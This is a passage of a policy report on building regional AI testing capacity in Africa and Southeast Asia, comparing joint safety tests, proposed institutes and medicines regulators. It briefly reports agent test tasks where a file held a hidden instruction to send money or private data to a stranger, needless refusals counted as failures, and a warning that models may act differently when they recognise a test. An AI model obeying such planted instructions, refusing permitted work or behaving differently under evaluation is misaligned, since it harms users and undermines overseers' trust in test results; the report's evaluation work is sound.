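The third test, in July 2025, covered AI agents, which carry out tasks by using tools such as email and web browsers. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The test added Hindi and dropped Cantonese and Malay.

Some tasks were plainly criminal, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send someone's money or private data to a stranger. Others were easy to mishandle, such as posting a batch of tweets when one contained a password. The tools were simulated, so no real money was at risk.

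| | Language test | Agent test |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | 10 | 9 |
| Prompts or tasks per language | Up to 699 | 156 |
| Average score of the better model | 85.1 percent | About 46 percent |
| Average score of the other model | 73.7 percent | About 23 percent |
| Disagreement between automated and human graders | Up to 18.9 percent | 15 to 41 percent, depending on grader and language |

Agents failed a task if they did something harmful, refused an innocent request or could not work the tools, so their low scores do not mean that they acted dangerously in most tasks. Around 30 percent of the innocent tasks in English failed for technical reasons. A ministry would need separate scores for harmful actions, needless refusals and technical failures, because each calls for a different remedy. Seah and colleagues similarly suggest reporting each type of task separately.

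The samples were also small. With 156 tasks, the better model's average score of 46 percent has a margin of error of about 8 points, so small differences between languages could be due to chance.

Automated grading worked less well than in the earlier test. The automated graders disagreed with people most in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. In one task, they treated a request to move money out of stolen accounts as innocent. The two automated graders were usually too lenient, but in Mandarin both were stricter than the human graders. A centre therefore couldn't measure a grader's bias in one language and use that figure to correct its results in another.

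The UK led a separate part of the exercise, on hacking tasks, which offers some guidance on cost. For the two models tested, allowing more than about a million tokens per task barely raised success rates, and repeating each task ten times instead of five did little to reduce uncertainty. These limits may not hold for newer models. The network's guidance cites other British work in which larger token budgets did raise success rates. A centre could run a small trial to find the right limit before paying for a full test.

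### Who runs the shared tests

A country can take part in a joint test without being able to repeat it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines what each institute did in the three exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya graded and analysed the Swahili answers in the language test and wrote ten new fraud tasks for the agent test, but there is no record of it running a model.

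Adan and colleagues call this a control gap. A country can supply questions, translations and staff without being able to decide what counts as harm or to rerun the test when a new model comes out. They acknowledge that they cannot tell from the records whether Kenya wanted a larger role. Canada, a much richer country, has no record of running a model either, so lack of money is not the only possible explanation.

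Kenya could repeat the Swahili language test if it had a suitable computer, because the prompts and scoring methods are public and anyone can download the two models. The agent test is harder to repeat because its better model is closed and because Adan and colleagues found no documented right for participants to reuse the materials.

A regional centre could split the work in a similar way, since the part that needs local people takes little time. Two models answering all 699 prompts would produce about 1,400 answers per language, which one person could grade in 70 hours at three minutes per answer. Adan and colleagues would want each country to lead at least one part of the test, including its scoring, and to have direct access to the models for several years.

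### Testing without a developer's permission

Testing a frontier model before its release is harder, because only the developer has it. UK AISI reported in an early account of its work that it had run several such tests. As Orembo notes, access largely depends on voluntary arrangements with developers, and a small regional body has little to offer them in return. Adan and colleagues examined twelve African evaluation projects and found none with documented access to an unreleased version or to the internal workings of a closed model.

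They conclude that the evidence from such projects arrives after the developer has decided to release the model. This is a serious problem for anyone trying to influence the release, but it matters less to a hospital in Asmara, which will usually be considering a model already on sale elsewhere and still has to decide whether to use it. A centre has three ways to inform that decision without a special agreement with the developer.

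| What the centre can reach | What it can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| The public interface of a closed model | Ask questions in local languages and compare models | Inspect the model's internal workings, remove its safeguards or keep an old version available |
| An open-weight model | Keep a fixed copy, repeat tests, examine its internal workings and see how local changes affect its safeguards | Learn how a finished product built on it will behave |
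| The deployer's complete system | Test the data, screens, staff and procedures together | Examine the supplier's model, unless the contract allows it |

The deployer's system is the most useful of these for a regional centre to test, and the one that government institutes elsewhere are least likely to cover. The centre needs permission from the ministry or hospital, which is easiest to write into the contract before the purchase.

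Public interfaces are convenient, but Adan and colleagues warn that researchers who probe closed models risk losing their accounts or facing legal threats. Many African projects also depend on temporary computing credits. IrokoBench, a set of tests in African languages, had to combine five short-term sources. A centre that planned to retest a chatbot after every update would need more reliable access to models and computing.

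Running open-weight models requires hardware, but not always much. One study in Adan and colleagues' sample tested software on fetal ultrasound scans from hospitals in five African countries and needed only one consumer-grade graphics card. But a team in Barcelona designed and analysed the study, and the African hospitals mainly supplied the scans. Buying computers would not have given the hospitals the expertise or authority to run such a study themselves.

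None of these routes would let a centre rule out the most dangerous capabilities. A closed model that refuses to help with a biological weapon may still have the knowledge to do so, and finding out can require a version without safeguards. A region would have to rely on institutes with such access, and would need to know which version they tested and how. Canada's institute argues that evaluators should publish as much as possible while withholding details that could help an attacker. NAAIMES warns that models may behave differently when they recognise a test, sometimes without saying so, which limits what any pre-deployment result proves.

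### Southeast Asia's safety network

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has chosen a network over a central laboratory. At a summit in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025, its leaders adopted the *Declaration on the Establishment of an ASEAN AI Safety Network* (ASEAN, 2025).

The network is supposed to support existing ASEAN bodies by pooling expertise, guiding policy and promoting good practice, according to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*. VietnamPlus' *ASEAN AI Safety Network to be based in Malaysia* also lists help with training, safeguards and preparing regulators. The US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected to Launch in 2026* (2025) adds research and work with industry and foreign partners. Testing could fit within this mandate, but none of these tasks requires the network to test systems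 or requires suppliers to submit them.

Malaysia promoted the network while it chaired ASEAN in 2025. Its digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, said a secretariat would open in Kuala Lumpur in early 2026 to coordinate the network, as Engku Ab Latif (2025) reported in *ASEAN AI Safety Network Regional HQ To Be Established In Kuala Lumpur*. In January 2026 he said ASEAN's digital ministers had endorsed the declaration, according to The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* (2026). It is unclear whether the secretariat has opened, how many staff it will have or what its budget is. Without a budget, it could organise meetings but would struggle to pay for translators, graders or computing.

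Foreign governments may provide some of this. On 17 November 2026, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, announced a partnership with ASEAN on AI safety and security, according to Sputnik Việt Nam's *ASEAN* (2026). Australia announced a digital cooperation package around the same time and wants to promote its own AI safety standards in the region, according to The Queenslander's *PM spruiks AI standards as world looks to US and China* (2026).

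Both countries have taken part in the joint tests and could share what they learned. But The Queenslander links Australia's plans to American efforts to take control of AI supply chains from China. Some ASEAN governments buy technology from both the United States and China, and might not trust a test that seemed to favour either. If the secretariat chose the tests itself and published its methods, foreign funding would be less of a problem.

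### What Singapore already does

Singapore has much of the testing capacity that the ASEAN network would need. It combines existing laws with voluntary guidance and testing tools such as AI Verify, as Russo, O'Connor and colleagues (2026) describe in *From dialogue to delivery*. Its Moonshot software ran the two language-based joint tests described above.

For the *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report*, Singapore's digital regulator, IMDA, also worked with institutes across nine Asia-Pacific countries on a common way to test models for cultural bias. The models made sweeping statements about religious practices such as wearing headscarves, according to Singapore Law Watch's *Landmark Singapore study flags racial, cultural, gender biases in AI models*. IMDA argues for a common method because nobody can test every language and culture alone, so countries must be able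 to rely on each other's results.

*Responsible AI Bench*, another Singaporean test, is closer to everyday use. GovTech, the government's technology agency, puts 50 hostile prompts to each model in four settings based on local uses. Some of the prompts come from web forums in Singlish, the local variety of English. The models refuse 87 percent of the prompts on average. Fifty prompts are enough to identify a weak model but too few to confirm that a strong one is safe, because a model that refused all 50 might still respond to as many as 6 percent of similar prompts.

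Singapore also started a Global AI Assurance Pilot in 2025 to explore how to test AI already in use in areas such as healthcare and finance. Such testing is much closer to a regional centre's job than testing a model on its own.

ASEAN could ask Singapore to do most of its testing, which would be quick and cheap, but other members would still have to write questions and grade answers, because a test built from Singlish forums is of little use for a health chatbot in Khmer or Lao. Singapore will also have its own priorities when it chairs ASEAN. *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows* (Baharudin, 2026) describes plans to get more companies using AI, with shared tools and easier movement of data, which would create more systems to test if they succeed.

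Singapore has been more ambitious at the United Nations, where its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, called in September 2026 for common testing standards and possibly a new international institution, according to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026).

### Do the institutes ignore everyday systems?

Other work supports Orembo's criticism that safety institutes study what models can do and overlook what happens when institutions use them. According to Digital Watch, Urvashi Aneja, who founded the research group Digital Futures Lab, argues that organisations close to real users can find risks that laboratory tests miss. Tiedrich (2026), in *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, makes the more technical point that tests often fail to predict real performance because the scores are inflated or the test conditions differ too much from real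 ones.

The institutes' published work only partly supports this, since some of it deals with everyday harms and deployed systems. The joint tests covered fraud, phishing and leaked personal data, and Kenya wrote some of the fraud tasks. Singapore's assurance pilot is about deployed systems, and the country's institute has published advice on testing a whole system, including how to build realistic test conditions.

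The criticism is fairer of their joint work. None of the three joint tests took place in a working hospital, bank or welfare office, and the agents used simulated tools. The tests mostly covered harms that a user or an outside attacker might try to make a model cause. A credit score that shuts out informal workers is a different kind of harm, because the institution causes it while using the system as intended.

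Some harms would be hard to find even with better simulations. Chenai Chair, of the Masakhane African Language Hub, warned at an event in New Delhi that farm advice in a male voice could increase violence against women in places with high gender inequality. The advice could be accurate and the model could pass every safety test, so to find this harm, someone would have to talk to the women who live with the model's users.

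### A network or a centre

Aneja spoke at the same event, the February 2026 launch of the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI. Its founders are Digital Futures Lab, the Global Center for AI Governance, ITS Rio, International Innovation Corps and a responsible AI centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. They are research and civil society organisations, so they can publish findings that might embarrass a government, but they have no official power to demand access to a system.

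The network announced five projects for its first year: multilingual tests, a classification of gender-related harms, guidelines for government purchasing, methods for evaluating effects on jobs, and AI tools for health workers. The purchasing guidelines may prove the most useful. Amir Banifatemi of the technology company Cognizant said at the launch that "there is no penalty of not being safe", and a purchasing rule could create such a penalty.

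A network has advantages over a single centre because its members already know their own languages and institutions, and it can start without a new building or a treaty. It can also include countries on different continents that share a language. But members can leave work to each other, and several networks may duplicate the same work. Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the Madras centre, pointed out at the launch that other AI safety networks were starting in Africa, in China and through the United Nations, and asked them to coordinate.

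Networks are also poorly suited to repeated testing. Adan and colleagues found no published joint test after the one in July 2025, and the United States did not take part in that test. A gap of more than a year is acceptable for research on methods but too long for a hospital whose supplier may update its chatbot several times in that period.

One solution would be for a network to have a small permanent team that holds the questions, pays for access to models, runs the tests and takes requests from ministries, while members write questions and grade answers in their own languages. ASEAN's planned secretariat could become such a team, but its members would have to give it a testing budget and agree which systems they must send it.

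## African proposals and the new centre in Eswatini

African researchers have gone further than ASEAN by proposing a permanent body to test AI for the whole continent, but nobody has built one yet. Kenya's AI safety institute is probably the closest. Adan and colleagues say it has a permanent evaluation team and a multi-year mandate, but they found no public record that it has its own computing power.

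### Four proposals

In *Towards Tech Self-Determination* (2024), Timcke argued that an African AI safety institute should study both technical faults and how AI changes who holds power. The institute would assess social effects, identify useful applications, examine supply chains and watch for military and propaganda uses.

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) gave the institute a clearer testing role. It would test models developed in Africa and try to get enough computing power to evaluate frontier models too. The paper also proposes test sets in at least 25 African languages. These would mainly support an early warning system for deepfakes and disinformation, so they would be of limited use to a hospital that needs to know whether a chatbot recommends the right dose.

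*Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* (Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo, 2025), a Brookings Institution brief, proposes starting smaller. It asks the Africa AI Council, an advisory body still being set up at the time, to convene a temporary group of experts and then create a permanent task force. The task force would make sure that models in use meet its safety standards. Once countries had their own AI safety units, it would gradually become a forum where those units share what they learn.

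Orembo is the most concerned with what happens after an institution adopts a system. The institute she proposes would work through the African Union (AU) and build on the AU's existing AI strategy and data policy. She would give civil society groups a formal role because they often hear about harm long before it appears in official records.

| | Timcke | Segun and colleagues | Wiaterek and colleagues | Orembo |
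|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Not specified | Not specified | Africa AI Council, perhaps with an existing research group | African Union |
| Legal mandate | Not specified | Not specified | A decision of the Council | Existing AU policies |
| Main tasks | Social impact assessment and policy coordination | Testing local and frontier models, research, policy advice | Safety standards for models in use, research on local risks | Testing imported systems in African languages and institutions |
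| National regulators | Would get help aligning their policies | Would get advice and training | Would get support in building their own units | Would share scarce expertise |
| Money | Not specified | Companies and non-profits, with no amount given | Not specified | Not specified |

The proposals are less independent than they look. Timcke and two of the three Brookings researchers also helped write the 2025 agenda, and Orembo works at Research ICT Africa, which the agenda lists as Timcke's institution. The agreement among the proposals is therefore weak evidence that governments want such a body.

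None of the four proposals explains how the body could demand a test. A task force under an advisory council could not make a ministry submit a system or a supplier hand over documents. Segun and colleagues come closest to an answer in a separate proposal for a permanent AU forum on AI safety, with an initial mandate of at least ten years. One of its jobs would be to negotiate with technology companies for the whole continent, and it could ask for testers to be given access as part of a deal.

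Lassina Zerbo, a former prime minister of Burkina Faso, has proposed a stronger body. At a security forum in Togo, he called for a single continental AI agency that would set standards, according to TechTrendsKE's *There Is Momentum for an African AI Authority*. The article suggests that the agency could also vet high-risk systems and certify that purchases are secure. It would have the power that is now missing only if governments agreed to transfer that power to it.

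### The Africa AI Council

The Council that the Brookings brief relied on now exists. Smart Africa, an alliance of about forty African countries, formally established it in November 2025 to make recommendations on AI, according to allAfrica's *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (2025). Seven of its fifteen members are government ministers. Of the other eight, three work for Google, Microsoft and the telecoms company Orange, two founded AI companies, and one is the Gates Foundation's director for Africa. TechAfrica News (2025) reported that the foundation also provided initial funding to develop the Council's strategy.

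A testing task force under this Council would have to examine products made by Council members' employers. This is one way an African institute could end up lending legitimacy to companies' plans, a risk Timcke warned about. The Council could reduce that risk by giving its members no say over which systems the task force tests or what it publishes.

Wiaterek and colleagues argued for the regional route partly because it would be faster. Experts had advised countries to allow 12 to 24 months or more to build national AI governance, whereas the Council could convene a working group immediately. However, the Council first met in person thirteen months after it was announced in February 2025, on the sidelines of a trade fair in Barcelona. *Smart Africa Highlights Key Outcomes from Africa AI Council’s First In-Person Meeting* (Wolfenden, 2026) reports progress on policy coordination, training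 and partnerships to speed up AI adoption, but not on testing. The Brookings researchers had predicted that the Council would avoid heavy regulation, and so far they seem to be right.

The African Union has a separate advisory group on AI, governance, peace and security. It has five members, one for each AU region, and a mandate to 2028, according to the Institute for Security Studies' *Infrastructure a must to boost Africa’s artificial intelligence sovereignty*. The group could advise a testing centre but is far too small to do the testing itself.

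### The centre in Eswatini

On 27 October 2026, the Eswatini Standards Authority (ESWASA) and AICE Africa launched an AI Safety and Standards Centre of Excellence in Mbabane, Eswatini's capital. ESWASA leads the centre, provides knowledge of standards and coordinates work within the country. AICE Africa contributes AI expertise, does the technical work and trains staff. The table, based on allAfrica's *Eswatini, Aice Africa to Establish Ai Safety Centre* (2026), shows how far each part had got at the launch.

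| Part of the centre | Status at the launch |
|---|---|
| Modernising ESWASA's own operations | First priority |
| EswasaOne, an AI platform for standards information, certification and inspections | In development |
| Training for auditors, regulators and standards officers | Planned |
| Laboratory for testing AI under African conditions | Proposed |
| Certification services | Under consideration |
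| Regional summit on AI safety and standards | Planned for July 2027 |

The centre therefore has no laboratory in which to test anyone's AI. It is also unclear who is paying for it, or how much.

Starting with ESWASA's own operations may be useful because EswasaOne will include a chat interface that answers questions about standards, and staff could learn to test AI by testing that interface. They could write questions in English and siSwati, set a limit on wrong answers and publish the results. Someone other than AICE Africa should grade the answers, since AICE Africa is responsible for the technical work.

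AICE Africa may face other conflicts of interest. Its founder, John Kamara, also founded Adanian Labs, which has supported more than 60 start-ups in five African countries, according to the Milken Institute's *John Kamara*. If one of these start-ups applied for a certificate, people with no connection to Kamara's businesses would need to assess it. A written rule requiring this would be easier to agree on before the first such company applies.

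The centre plans to use ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, and ISO/IEC 23894, which gives guidance on managing risk. Following these standards would not show whether a chatbot gives correct answers in siSwati. The proposed laboratory would fill this gap if, as the partners intend, it took account of African languages, data, infrastructure and social conditions.

The partners say certification will depend on validated methods, qualified staff and suitable accreditation. A certificate issued before these are in place could do more harm than good, because a ministry that trusted it might stop checking the system itself.

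The centre is national for now. ESWASA is the only public authority leading it, although the partners want to work with other countries in the region.

### The Cape Town hub

The African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security has begun its research. The University of Cape Town (UCT) runs it with the Global Center on AI Governance, the research organisation whose staff led the 2025 agenda. Canada's International Development Research Centre and the British foreign ministry fund it through their AI4D programme. AI4D's *Launch of the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security* (2025) describes work on making AI systems reliable and on defending them against attack. The hub is one of 13 such laboratories worldwide, according to UCT News' *UCT leads global conversation on AI safety*.

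Its main research so far is on how AI harms women and girls. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026) describes "learning circles" in which researchers and community organisations identify kinds of harm and start a register of them. This could help testers a good deal by alerting them to risks they would not otherwise know to test for, such as farm advice in a male voice leading to violence at home.

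The hub also plans to train people. UCT AI Initiative's *About the Hub* lists university courses, quarterly hackathons, and workshops on red-teaming, in which participants try to make a system misbehave. There are also research places for 15 honours students, four master's students and one doctoral student. If even a few of these students went on to work in testing, they would help a centre that needs half a dozen specialists.

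The hub offers policymakers toolkits and technical help, but it does not provide a testing service to which a ministry could send a system for a verdict. Its grant runs for several years, which is better than the short-term computing credits that many African projects depend on. Still, like all twelve projects that Adan and colleagues studied, the hub relies on resources with an end date.

The Global Center on AI Governance has also partnered with Google on training for African data protection authorities and with Meta on aligning AI rules across Africa, the Middle East and Turkey. If the hub started testing these companies' products, it would need other funders for that work and an outside reviewer. The partnerships don't prove bias, and the hub's research on gender harms does little to serve the companies' interests.

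### One centre, several hubs or a national body

Africa could have one continental centre, several hubs that each serve a group of countries, or a national body such as Eswatini's that also works for its neighbours. Countries can save a lot of money by sharing specialists, but they get most of that saving well before all of them share a single centre. Suppose that any testing body needs at least six specialists, such as engineers, a statistician and a lawyer, and that each costs €40,000 a year.

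| Arrangement | Specialists | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| A body in each of 54 countries | 324 | €13 million |
| Five hubs | 30 | €1.2 million |
| One continental centre | 6 | €0.24 million |

Moving from 54 bodies to five saves almost €12 million a year, and moving from five to one saves less than €1 million more. The second saving would probably be smaller, because a single body would need more than six people to serve the continent. Grading costs depend on the number of languages, so at the earlier estimate of €2,400 per language, grading one chatbot in 25 languages would cost €60,000 under any of these arrangements.

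Cost does not settle the choice between one centre and five, so languages matter more. Shared languages favour hubs, particularly in East Africa, where several countries use Swahili. The East African Community, a bloc of neighbouring states, has adopted a regional AI fund and a coordination framework, according to the news site iAfrica, so a hub there might already have a host and funding. Portuguese is harder to assign to a regional hub because Angola, Mozambique and Guinea-Bissau are in different parts of the continent, but one hub could write the Portuguese tests for all three.

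Laws also differ between countries. Mozambique's legal system comes from Portugal's, while Kenya's comes from England's. Contract clauses that give testers access to a supplier's documents, and tests of whether a welfare decision was lawful, may need rewriting for each legal system. A hub whose members have similar laws could reuse more of these clauses and tests.

Rules on personal data could stop a central laboratory from getting the records it needs. Segun and colleagues count 36 African countries with data protection laws, and such laws often restrict sending personal records abroad. A centre could instead send staff to run the test on a hospital's own computers and take away only the totals. A hub a few hours away could make these visits more cheaply and more often than a laboratory on the other side of the continent.

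Regional bodies may also have less public support than governments. *Building Capacity for Artificial Intelligence in Africa* (2025), a survey across several African countries, asked who should be responsible for governing AI. Most respondents emphasised governments, followed by universities and regional bodies such as the AU. The Stimson Center's *Priorities for Africa* (2026) also recommends national oversight of AI, because people experience its harms locally. A regional centre would fit this view if it tested systems for national authorities and left the decisions to them.

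The country that hosts a centre could try to control it. Police in Uganda said facial recognition cameras had helped them track down and arrest more than 836 suspects, and Segun and colleagues report activists' concerns about how the police would use the cameras. Researchers at a centre in Kampala might find it hard to publish evidence that the cameras misidentify people. Eswatini is an absolute monarchy, so a centre led by its standards authority could have similar trouble publishing a critical report on a government system.

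Several hubs would make this problem easier to manage, because a hub in one country could test the systems of a country that hosts another. With a single centre, members would have to rely on safeguards such as a board with seats for other governments, a bank account outside the host's control, and a written right to publish. A national body that serves its neighbours needs the same safeguards, but has less reason to accept them because it existed before the neighbours joined.

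Eswatini's small size may be an advantage, because other southern African countries might worry less about its influence than about South Africa's. But they would also want to know where Eswatini would find the specialists, and Cape Town is a more obvious place to recruit them.

The most practical arrangement is probably a few hubs and one small office that keeps the test methods and shared questions. TechTrendsKE favours a similar arrangement, with a light continental secretariat and regional centres for the technical work. Three or four neighbouring countries could start the first hub, and later groups could use its methods.

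### Too slow, too weak or too strict

Continental bodies in Africa can take years to start operating, as the African Medicines Agency did, and then struggle for money. The AU's AI strategy already calls for common technical standards and an annual safety conference, but Segun and colleagues acknowledge that its success depends on whether member states turn it into policy and law. TechTrendsKE warns that an AU institute might move too slowly to keep up with the technology, while a donor-funded body might publish good advice that nobody has to follow.

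Wiaterek and colleagues would avoid some of the delay by building on existing groups, such as the ILINA Program or the MIND Institute at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg. A research group can begin testing without a treaty. The proposal does less to solve the funding problem. Even a tiny share of the announced $60 billion Africa AI fund would pay for a centre, if the money arrives, but a centre needs a dependable budget every year.

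A well-funded centre could still have its findings ignored. Segun and colleagues cite an index in which only 11 of 41 African countries showed any activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability. The index covers 2021 to 2023, so it misses recent progress, but newer evidence is only slightly more encouraging. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026) covers 35 official speeches and statements and the AI strategies of twelve countries and the AU. Governments treated AI mainly as a means of development, and their safety promises probably exceeded what their institutions could deliver. Zimbabwe's 2026 strategy, for example, provides for several new bodies, none of which was operating when iAfrica reported on the strategy.

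Proponents reply that regulators neglect these risks partly because they lack evidence from their own countries. Wiaterek and colleagues call this shortage of research one of the main bottlenecks that their task force could address. Some authorities could use test results straight away. Orembo points to Kenya's communications regulator, which has set up a sandbox to supervise new AI applications.

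Evidence will help officials who want to act but don't know how, though it will do little where officials would rather not know. Even without a regulator, a health ministry can refuse to buy a chatbot that fails its evaluation. That would not protect people from a private lender's credit score, so a centre would need regulators' cooperation to have much effect outside government.

Countries routinely set safety rules for medicines and cars that they import, and testing an AI system takes far less computing than building one. Some critics still object that Africa is trying to regulate technology it does not own, the Institute for Security Studies reports. The institute argues that investment in electricity, data centres and internet connections is essential to African control over AI. The case for investment is strong, because about 600 million Africans have no electricity.

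Two African projects show how little equipment some evaluations need. Of the twelve projects, Adan and colleagues rated only these two as highly independent. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, used about 20 hours of processing on high-end chips to study how much recorded speech is needed for reliable speech recognition in African languages. SAfriSenti, a South African project on software that detects sentiment in text, used university hardware and some rented computing, and volunteers labelled the data. Neither project tested a complete system for a ministry, but both teams ran their own experiments and published the results without needing a technology company's permission.

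Testing could also keep useful systems from people who need them. A farmer whose crop is dying may be better off with an imperfect chatbot than with no advice. Wiaterek and colleagues argue that safety work and innovation support each other, because people are more likely to benefit from tools that suit local conditions. That may be true over several years, but it does not help a farmer who needs advice this season.

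The length of the delay depends mostly on the queue. In the chatbot example, 20 graders could finish in about two weeks. But if a centre could complete 12 full tests a year and received 20 requests a year, 16 systems would be waiting after two years, and the next applicant would wait 16 months. Ministries would have good reason to bypass the centre.

A centre could prevent this by giving every system a light assessment first, like those GIZ paid for, and reserving full tests for systems that could seriously hurt someone. Twenty light assessments would take one person about ten weeks. If eight of the twenty systems then needed a full test, the centre would still have spare capacity. It could also accept a deadline. If it missed the deadline, the ministry could launch the system on a small scale, with an agronomist or nurse checking every answer, and expand the launch only after the system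 passed.

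## Medicines, accreditation and car safety: how older regional bodies work

Countries have shared testing in other fields for years. In Africa and the Caribbean, regional bodies review medicines but leave the final decision to each government. In southern Africa, one organisation accredits laboratories for more than a dozen countries. In Latin America, a car safety programme publishes crash ratings that manufacturers don't have to act on. A regional AI centre could copy many of these bodies' methods, but medicines, laboratories and cars change less than a chatbot does.

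### The African Medicines Agency

The African Medicines Agency (AMA) is a treaty body of the African Union. According to the European Medicines Agency's *African Medicines Agency (African Union)*, African governments started a programme to align their medicines rules in 2009 and decided in 2012 to build an agency on it. They adopted the treaty in 2019, and it came into force in November 2021, after 15 countries ratified it. The agency began work in Kigali, Rwanda, in October 2025, 13 years after the decision to build it.

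Many countries have yet to join the African Medicines Agency. By February 2026, 31 had ratified its treaty (Health Policy Watch, *Call for 24 Countries to Ratify African Medicines Agency Treaty ‘Without Delay’*). Nigeria's ratification in October brought the total to 34 of the African Union's 55 members (Obinna, 2026, *Nigeria joins African Medicines Agency as 34th AU member state*). South Africa, which has one of the continent's stronger regulators, had not ratified by July. The agency's director general, Delese Mimi Darko, told Adepoju (2026, *Africa’s New Medicines Regulator Wants to be More than Another Approval Channel*) that many governments are willing but need time for their lawyers to review the treaty and their parliaments to approve it. Until they ratify, the agency can't train their regulators, and they can't use its approvals in the normal way.

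The agency will concentrate on vaccines, complex products, and medicines that are particularly important to public health, such as those for malaria and tuberculosis. It will leave paracetamol and ordinary antibiotics to national regulators, because a continental review would add little. Similarly, an AI centre could let a ministry evaluate its own chatbot if the chatbot only gives out office opening hours.

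Companies will bring their products to the African Medicines Agency, which will draw its reviewers from national regulators. In October 2026 the agency set up seven expert committees, on subjects such as clinical trials, inspections and laboratory testing, according to allAfrica's *African Medicines Agency Names Expert Committees to Strengthen Drug Regulation* (2026). One committee covers medical devices, diagnostics and emerging technologies, and might eventually look at clinical AI. That could help in cases like AI Consult, the Nairobi tool that Kenya's regulator decided was outside its remit. But each country would still make its own decision, because the agency only advises national regulators.

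In a trial run before the agency opened, African experts jointly assessed 21 medicines between November 2023 and October 2025. They approved 12 for a new continental list and rejected two, and the applicants withdrew the other seven. The European Medicines Agency does not explain the withdrawals. An AI centre would need a rule about withdrawals, because a supplier that expects a bad result could withdraw its chatbot and sell it to a country that does not know about the test.

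The trial run also shows that joint testing can start before there is a treaty. The experts worked under the older harmonisation programme, with money from the European Medicines Agency and the Gates Foundation. A few health ministries could start testing AI together in the same way and decide later whether they need a permanent legal body.

The agency's long-term funding is less clear. The treaty lets its members set annual contributions, and the European Union has given €10 million for a support project that runs until January 2029. But Adepoju reports there is no detailed public account of the agency's budget, staff or expected income. Darko says the agency "is only as strong as its agencies", so national regulators need money too.

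### Joint reviews and separate decisions

The East African Community has much more experience with joint reviews. A company submits one application, and experts from several countries assess it together and recommend for or against approval. The company must then register the medicine in each country where it wants to sell it. In about ten years, seven national regulators reviewed around 202 products this way and recommended 107, according to *Evaluation of good review practices in member authorities*.

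*Pharmaceutical regulatory harmonization in Africa* (Niyibizi, Mugisha and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median time for a joint review fell from 553 days in 2015 to 259 days in 2023, while applications rose from 9 to 44 a year. But national registration after a positive recommendation took a median of seven months, against a target of three, so a company might wait around 15 months in total.

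That is slower than applying directly to some countries, as the table shows. The national figures are averages for generic medicines that got a full review, and come from Ngum, Ndomondo-Sigonda and colleagues (2024), *Evaluation of the review models and approval timelines of authorities*.

| Route | Year | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Tanzania alone | 2023 | 85 |
| Uganda alone | 2023 | 284 |
| Rwanda alone | 2023 | 735 |
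| Kenya alone | 2021 | 739 |
| East African joint review | 2023 | 259, then about 210 for national registration |

The comparison is rough, because the joint reviews may have involved more difficult products. Still, a company that mainly wants to sell in Tanzania has little reason to choose the joint route, while one that wants to sell in Kenya and Rwanda might save a lot of time. A regional AI centre could have the same problem with its most capable members. For example, if Kenya could test a chatbot on its own in a month, it would not want to wait for a committee of seven countries.

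Joint assessment can be cheap. Each joint recommendation from ZaZiBoNa, a similar scheme in southern Africa, cost about $2,768. But countries registered only 152 of 235 products after joint assessment, which Niyibizi and colleagues attribute to incomplete national uptake. Applicants still have to pay each country's registration fee.

Companies choose which medicines to submit, and they don't necessarily choose the ones patients need most. In Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda, 28 to 50 percent of essential medicines were not registered, while non-essential products made up 58 to 71 percent of registrations. These figures cover national registration in general, so the joint reviews did not cause the problem. An AI evaluation centre that tested only what suppliers sent it could easily spend its time on harmless products whose makers wanted a good report, while nobody examined a dangerous welfare algorithm.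 Ministries and regulators should be able to send it systems too.

The evidence for these schemes is mostly about speed. Niyibizi and colleagues collected 19 documents, did not grade their quality, and found almost nothing on whether joint reviews improved health. They also found that dependence on donors was a recurring problem.

### Relying on someone else's review

A regulator that relies on another body's review is still responsible for its own decision. Mutual recognition goes further, because each side agrees in advance to accept the other's results. Ngum and colleagues describe three levels of review, which a centre could adapt for AI.

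| Type of review | What a medicines regulator does | What an AI centre could do |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirms that a trusted regulator approved the medicine and that this is the same product | Confirms that another centre tested the same version, in the same language and for the same use |
| Abridged | Accepts the earlier scientific review and looks at local conditions, such as climate and medical practice | Accepts earlier tests of the model and tests local languages, phone connections and staff |
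| Full | Assesses all the evidence | Tests the complete system from the beginning |

Reliance saves a lot of time. Uganda uses a verification route for products recommended by the East African scheme or reviewed through a World Health Organization (WHO) procedure. In 2023, it took an average of 43 days to verify generic medicines, compared with 284 days for full reviews of generics. If every East African country verified recommended products as quickly as Uganda does, the total wait after a joint application would fall from about 15 months to about 10.

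Countries set different conditions for relying on each other's medicine approvals. Tanzania requires approval from at least two reference countries, and no rejection from any other, for an abridged review. It does not use verification because it has no policy of mutual recognition yet. Members of a regional AI centre would also have to decide whose tests to trust. Tanzania's rule against earlier rejections would be useful for AI, but only if evaluators publish their bad results.

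For most AI systems, an abridged review would be most sensible. If a government institute has already tested whether a model helps people make weapons, a centre in Nairobi could use that result and spend its own money on testing in Swahili and Gikuyu. Verification would be safe only in unusual cases, such as a Portuguese medical chatbot that two similar hospitals use for the same purpose and the same kinds of patients. Even then, staff at the two hospitals might respond to it differently.

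### The Caribbean Regulatory System

The Caribbean Regulatory System does almost nothing but abridged reviews. It serves the 15 members of the Caribbean Community, which have a total population of about 17 million. According to *An evaluation of the Caribbean regulatory system centralized assessment process for medicines* (Liberti, Extavour and colleagues, 2020), the system began with one full-time officer and one or two part-time ones, all pharmacists, and later got enough money for two full-time posts.

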